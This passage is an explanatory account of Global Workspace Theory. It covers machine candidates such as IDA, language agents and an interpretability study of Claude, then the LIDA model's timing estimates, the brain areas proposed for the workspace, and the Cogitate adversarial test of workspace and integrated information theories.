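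The indicators from GWT are specialised modules that can work in parallel, a limited workspace with selective attention, a broadcast to all modules, and attention that depends on the workspace's current state. The last lets a system call on one module after another to solve a complex problem. IDA, a program that assigns sailors to jobs, arguably comes close to meeting all four, but few people would call it conscious. The indicators therefore work better as evidence of consciousness than as a definition of it.

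Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini criticised Franklin's line of work because its researchers had generally not defended necessary and sufficient conditions for consciousness. They also thought very simple systems like IDA were vulnerable to the "small model objection", according to which a theory is too permissive if a tiny program can satisfy it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own candidate for consciousness is the language agent, a program that stores observations, beliefs, desires and plans as text and uses a language model to process them. They began with the simulated characters of Smallville, a virtual town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Everything a character perceives enters a single memory without having to compete for a place, so they judged that the characters would probably not be conscious under GWT.

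Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then proposed a different arrangement, in which separate modules for perception, beliefs, and desires and plans would work in parallel and compete for 50 places in a central workspace. The ten most salient perceptions would always get in. The other 40 would go to the beliefs, desires and plans that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. The workspace would form coherent plans from this material and send the results back to the modules for beliefs and for desires and plans. They called the changes technically trivial and concluded that such an agent would have phenomenal consciousness if GWT is correct.

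Much depends on the version of GWT. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not require a small workspace, because a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would surely not stop being conscious. They do not require rich perception either, and their conditions do not mention a self-system. Baars's version included both a self-system and a narrow workspace. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel names higher-order theory and integrated information theory as probably GWT's two best-known rivals. These theories have different implications for machines.

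In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's researchers looked for a workspace that nobody had designed in the company's language model, Claude. They described a small set of internal patterns, each of which makes the model more likely to say a particular word later. These patterns, which the researchers call the J-space, hold a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

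In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. When they replaced the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". This is stronger evidence than an accurate report alone, because it shows that the report depends on the internal content. In another experiment, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Many processes evidently use the same pattern, as GWT would predict.

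The researchers also tested what happened when they removed the J-space, a kind of test that was missing for IDA's broadcast. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. When they asked it to describe its own experience, its language became flatter. The same happened when it described another person's experience in an imagined scene, so the result gives little evidence about whether the model has experiences of its own. Anthropic likewise states that the findings do not show whether Claude feels anything.

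These experiments provide much better evidence for a useful workspace than the Navy project did, although Claude's design is less like the one Baars described. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the J-space's content passes forward through the model's layers in a single sweep, rather than being exchanged with separate modules in a loop. According to the survey, agents with a shared memory for perception, planning and action are closer to GWT's indicator than a language model alone. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), a commentary on the Anthropic study, Dehaene and Naccache discussed the similarities to the human workspace and their limits, and proposed further tests based on findings about the human brain.

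## 2011–2013: matching the model to the brain

In their 2003 paper, Baars and Franklin listed some "plausible brain bases" for the steps of the cognitive cycle. Early visual and auditory cortex would begin analysing a sight or sound unconsciously, and other sensory areas would recognise objects and words. The broadcast would be correlated firing that spreads from sensory cortex to the parietal and frontal lobes, the hippocampus and the basal ganglia. Frontal areas would then prepare an action, and motor cortex would start it.

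They continued the list in *Neural Correlates of the LIDA Model* (2008), a table that pairs each LIDA module with brain areas that may do the same work. They marked the rows they agreed on in green and the unresolved ones in red. But such a list is weak evidence for a model, because the same areas could fit many different theories. Timing is a stricter test because a predicted time can turn out to be wrong.

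### How long a cycle takes

Early estimates of the cognitive cycle's length were conjectures. In 2003, Baars and Franklin suggested a minimum of 200 milliseconds (ms), with up to twenty overlapping cycles a second. In 2005, Franklin and his co-authors estimated five to ten cycles a second, and the 2009 paper gave about 300 ms per cycle. In *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (2011), Madl, Baars and Franklin estimated 260–390 ms by combining results from published experiments.

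They allowed 80–100 ms for perception, meaning the recognition of a simple stimulus in good conditions. In epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull, researchers could tell from activity at the back of the brain what kind of object a patient was seeing, as early as 100 ms after it appeared. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, gives a similar figure. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which disrupts a patch of cortex with a magnetic pulse, impairs vision most when the pulse comes 80–100 ms after the stimulus and hardly at all when it comes later. The TMS result is the strongest evidence because it shows that vision depends on the area's activity at that moment.

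To estimate when the broadcast starts, Madl and colleagues looked for when activity spreads beyond the sensory areas, often by comparing trials on which people did and did not see the same stimulus. In recordings from inside the skull, this happened at 200–300 ms for masked words. Scalp EEG gave 270 ms, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, gave 240 ms. People are also worst at spotting a second target when it follows the first by about 225 ms, as expected if the first still occupied the workspace. Madl and colleagues used only the earliest time from each study because later activity might already be part of choosing an action. They concluded that the broadcast starts 200–280 ms after the stimulus.

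This method assumes that consciousness begins when the signal spreads. All of these recordings are also consistent with the view that experience arises earlier, in sensory cortex.

Madl and colleagues obtained most of their estimates of how long action selection takes by subtraction. In one experiment, people took 279 ms on average to respond to a stimulus. Subtracting 200 ms for the time before the broadcast starts and 20 ms for the signal to travel from motor cortex to the hand leaves about 60 ms, the bottom of their range. The top of the range, 110 ms, fits an eye-movement study in which failed attempts to change a planned movement began 107 ms sooner than successful ones. They discarded an estimate of 20 ms from a TMS study as an outlier.

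The shortest cycle is therefore 200 + 60 = 260 ms and the longest 280 + 110 = 390 ms. Perception is not added separately because it falls within the time before the broadcast. Madl and colleagues noted that these totals are close to ordinary reaction times. This is to be expected for the lower total, since its 60 ms came from a reaction time.

They called the figures working estimates and warned that the experiments used very simple stimuli and mostly involved no memory recall. Later evidence makes the warning more important. In *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) reviewed experiments in which a second task delayed conscious perception well beyond 300 ms. In others, a cue given as late as 900 ms after a faint flash still made people conscious of the flash. So the 200–280 ms range probably applies when a stimulus is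 easy to perceive and has someone's full attention, but it is doubtful that it applies to every cycle.

### One theta wave, one conscious moment

Madl and colleagues also used brain rhythms to estimate the cycle's length. Groups of neurons that represent the same object tend to fire in step at gamma frequencies (30–150 Hz). In theta-gamma coupling, a slower theta wave (4–7 Hz) sets the timing of these faster rhythms. Madl and colleagues adopted the hypothesis that consciousness arises when this coupling joins such groups across the brain. The groups fall out of step before new ones form, so each theta wave carries one conscious content. A theta wave lasts about 140–250 ms, which sets a minimum length for the cycle.

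On this view, consciousness comes in separate moments, and people don't notice the short unconscious gaps between them, just as they don't notice the gaps between the frames of a film.

The main evidence comes from binocular rivalry. When each eye sees a different picture, people are conscious of one and then the other, although neither picture changes. Sam Doesburg and colleagues found that networks in the gamma range formed and dissolved at theta rates, in time with these switches. The rhythm is a good match for the changes in experience, but this does not show that it produces them, since some other change in the brain could cause both.

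### A light, a button and a moving line

In 2005, Franklin and his co-authors had conceded that their model did not predict numerical data from experiments. In 2011, Madl and colleagues described two programs, built on a partly finished version of LIDA, whose results they could compare with human measurements.

The reaction-time agent's simulated world contains only a light and a button, which the agent has to press as soon as the light turns green. Over 30 trials, the agent took 283 ms on average. People take about 200 ms, not counting the time the signal takes to reach the hand. Madl and colleagues considered the two times comparable and explained the difference by saying that people expect the light to change and prepare the movement in advance, which LIDA could not yet do.

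The agent's average is weak evidence that the model is right. Madl and colleagues set its attention codelets to run every 200 ms and its action selection every 110 ms, taking both numbers from the brain studies described above. They said they built the agent mainly to adjust such settings until the cycle ran at human speed. The task also made little use of the workspace, because only one coalition competed for the broadcast and only one action was possible. Three older models of human performance, ACT-R, EPIC and the Model Human Processor, have no conscious broadcast, but their standard times for perceiving, deciding and moving also add up to 200–240 ms.

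Madl and colleagues' correction puts people's choice of response at 170–200 ms after the light changes, but they estimated that the broadcast starts at 200 ms at the earliest. Expectation could shorten the choice that follows a broadcast, but it could not make the choice come before the broadcast. Either conscious perception can start sooner than they estimated, or people press the button without waiting for it. LIDA's automatized actions would allow the second explanation, but the LIDA agent always goes through a broadcast before it responds.

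The other program repeated an experiment by the psychologist Alan Allport on whether consciousness comes in separate frames. John Stroud had proposed in the 1950s that it does. On his hypothesis, the frames never overlap, and people lose all information about the order of events within a frame.

Allport showed people a horizontal line that jumped upwards through 12 positions on a screen. The screen then stayed blank for as long as the climb had taken, before the line started again from the bottom. Each person controlled the speed of the cycle. When it was slow, they saw one line jumping, and when it was fast enough, they saw 12 lines flickering together without any movement.

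Stroud's hypothesis implies that the movement disappears at two cycle times, one twice as long as the other. At the longer one, frames that contain the whole climb alternate with blank frames. At the shorter one, the climb and the blank fit into a single frame. Someone who gradually speeds the display up should stop at the longer time, and someone who starts fast and slows it down should stop at the shorter one. The rival hypothesis, that the conscious moment is a window sliding continuously over events, implies the same threshold in both directions. Allport also ran a version in which the line used the whole screen and restarted without a pause.

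| Cycle time at which movement disappears | People (mean of 12) | LIDA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Half screen, speeding up | 95.5 ms | 96 ms |
| Half screen, slowing down | 81.4 ms | 96 ms |
| Full screen, speeding up | 86.2 ms | 84 ms |
| Full screen, slowing down | 70.7 ms | 84 ms |

The human thresholds differ by about 15 ms depending on whether people speed the display up or slow it down, far from the factor of two that Stroud's hypothesis requires. Madl and colleagues treated this difference as not significant, and their agent shows no difference. The agent matches people well when the display speeds up but is 13–15 ms too slow when it slows down.

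LIDA avoids Stroud's problem because a percept that is important or recent can stay conscious from one separate frame into the next. This makes the model compatible with Allport's results, but a continuous model with a sliding window also predicts a single threshold. The results therefore count against Stroud without favouring LIDA over the continuous model. The thresholds are also under 100 ms, so they do not directly test the estimate that a cycle lasts 260–390 ms.

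Madl and colleagues acknowledged that a match obtained by adjusting parameters proves neither their hypotheses about the cycle nor their timings. They proposed the much better test of finding one set of parameters that reproduces many different experiments without readjustment. Their own two simple tasks were a small start. The following year, the University of Memphis group published a LIDA model of the attentional blink, which extended the work to a third task.

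### A workspace with no fixed place

In 2012, Franklin, Steve Strain and colleagues returned to matching LIDA to the brain in "Global Workspace Theory, its LIDA Model and the Underlying Neuroscience". In 2013, Franklin, Strain, Ryan McCall and Baars published "Conceptual Commitments of the LIDA Model of Cognition". They use "conceptual commitment" to mean a tentative hypothesis that lets researchers model a whole mind before specialists agree about its parts. The term fairly describes LIDA's links to the brain at the time, since most were assumptions that nobody had tested individually. Other researchers published commentaries on the paper, and Strain and Franklin replied in the same issue of the journal.

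*Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsøy, 2013) contains the fullest statement about the brain. They started from the observation that a person's experience at any moment is unified and consistent, yet over a lifetime it can be about almost anything. None of the brain's many highly connected areas seems able to handle all these contents. They therefore proposed that the workspace is a function that different regions of the cortex and thalamus perform at different times.

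In their account, areas that represent different features of a scene exchange signals until one coalition of areas wins and broadcasts to other areas for about 100–200 ms. Those areas signal back, which can prolong the broadcast. The cerebellum cannot do this, because its modules work in parallel with little exchange between them. That would explain why damage to it can ruin fine movement but leave conscious experience largely intact.

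A broadcast can start in any region of the cortex and thalamus. It may start in the first visual area, which has the finest spatial detail, when a person sees a single star, and in areas that recognise objects when the person sees a coffee cup. It would start nearer the front of the brain when a person feels that a word is on the tip of their tongue.

Baars and colleagues used global broadcasting to explain why accurate report works as a test of consciousness. When someone points at a star, a broadcast from the visual cortex reaches the frontal lobes, where a second coalition forms and broadcasts the decision to point. Any content that reaches the whole system also reaches the areas that control voluntary action, so people can report it in many ways. This strengthens the theory, which had previously used report as a measure without explaining why it worked.

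Some of the evidence comes from monkeys that saw a different picture with each eye, which causes rivalry, where perception alternates between the two pictures. Most of the cells recorded in the lateral prefrontal cortex followed the picture the monkey perceived. But removing the prefrontal cortex on both sides does not abolish rivalry. Baars and colleagues took the two findings to mean that no single region is responsible. This is reasonable, but the findings also fit a theory in which the prefrontal cortex receives conscious contents without helping to make them conscious.

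Baars and colleagues predicted that the hippocampus helps to produce conscious perception as well as memories. The patient HM lost most of his hippocampus on both sides to surgery, and afterwards he could not form new memories of events but seemed to perceive normally. Baars and colleagues replied that the brain reorganises after an injury and that standard tests might miss a subtle loss. They could be right. But if the workspace has no fixed place and damaged brains compensate, the theory is so flexible that very few injuries could count against it.

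The 2013 paper also loosened the timing, allowing conscious moments to follow any rhythm from 4 to 12 Hz, where the 2011 paper had relied on theta alone. Baars and colleagues suggested that the brain's typical electrical response to a significant stimulus, which lasts about 600 ms, reflects one perception-action cycle. They did not explain why this is much longer than 390 ms. They acknowledged that it is hard to derive testable predictions from an architecture as large as LIDA.

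### The neuronal workspace and its test

In 1998, Dehaene, the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux and Michel Kerszberg had taken a different approach by proposing the global neuronal workspace. It ties Baars's idea to neurons with long fibres that connect distant brain areas in both directions. These neurons are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex, which therefore has a key role, although Mashour and colleagues stress that the network also includes parietal and other areas.

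The model's central event is ignition. A stimulus first sends a wave of activity forward through the sensory areas. If the wave is strong enough, signals returning from higher areas amplify it until the whole network suddenly supports one content and suppresses the rest. Dehaene and Changeux simulated this with model neurons and reproduced two ways people miss a stimulus, masking and inattention. In people, brain activity on seen and unseen trials diverges sharply around 200–300 ms, much as Madl and colleagues had assumed.

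In his lectures, Dehaene (2026) still presents Baars's specialised parallel processors as the basis of the workspace model. LIDA and the neuronal workspace differ mainly in scope. LIDA covers perception, memory, learning and action but seldom makes a precise prediction about the brain. The neuronal workspace covers much less but predicts where and when events in the brain should happen, so it was the version other researchers could test.

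The Cogitate consortium tested the neuronal workspace theory against its rival, integrated information theory, which places consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories helped design the study. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The two sides agreed in advance what would count as a pass or a failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded their brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, MEG or electrodes inside the skull.

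Supporters of the neuronal workspace predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry the conscious content and would ignite twice, when the picture appeared and when it vanished. The first prediction was partly right. From prefrontal recordings, a computer could tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy, compared with more than 95% from the back of the brain, but it mostly could not tell which way a face was turned. The prefrontal cortex generally did not ignite when the picture vanished. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argue that poor sensitivity cannot explain this failure, because the same sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared. Integrated information theory also failed an important test, because areas at the back of the cortex did not stay synchronised as it required.

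Ferrante and colleagues tested proposals about brain areas and said that the computational core of either theory is hard to test directly. Four years earlier, Baars, Geld and Kozma had written in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (2021) that GWT does not require the prefrontal cortex for conscious vision but does not rule out a role for it. The weak prefrontal results therefore do not contradict Baars's version in the way they challenge Dehaene and Changeux's.

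They are still hard to reconcile with the 2013 paper, which predicted that a conscious content spreads "globally to all other regions" for about 100 ms. People who look at a face in plain view are presumably conscious of which way it is turned, so the broadcast should carry that information to the prefrontal cortex. Perhaps it did, in a form the recordings could not detect. Otherwise, the broadcast is less global than Baars and Franklin supposed, and areas may receive only the parts of a content they can use.

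LIDA's repeated cycles raise a further problem, because the model should broadcast a picture several times if someone stays conscious of it for 1.5 seconds. In the Cogitate recordings, the prefrontal information about faces and objects lasted only about 0.2–0.4 seconds, however long the picture stayed up. Later broadcasts might have occurred at different moments on different trials and so been lost in the analysis, or people's attention might have moved on. The consortium did not set out to test this prediction, but other researchers now can, using its combined MEG and EEG recordings, which it released and described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026). Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories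 of consciousness*.
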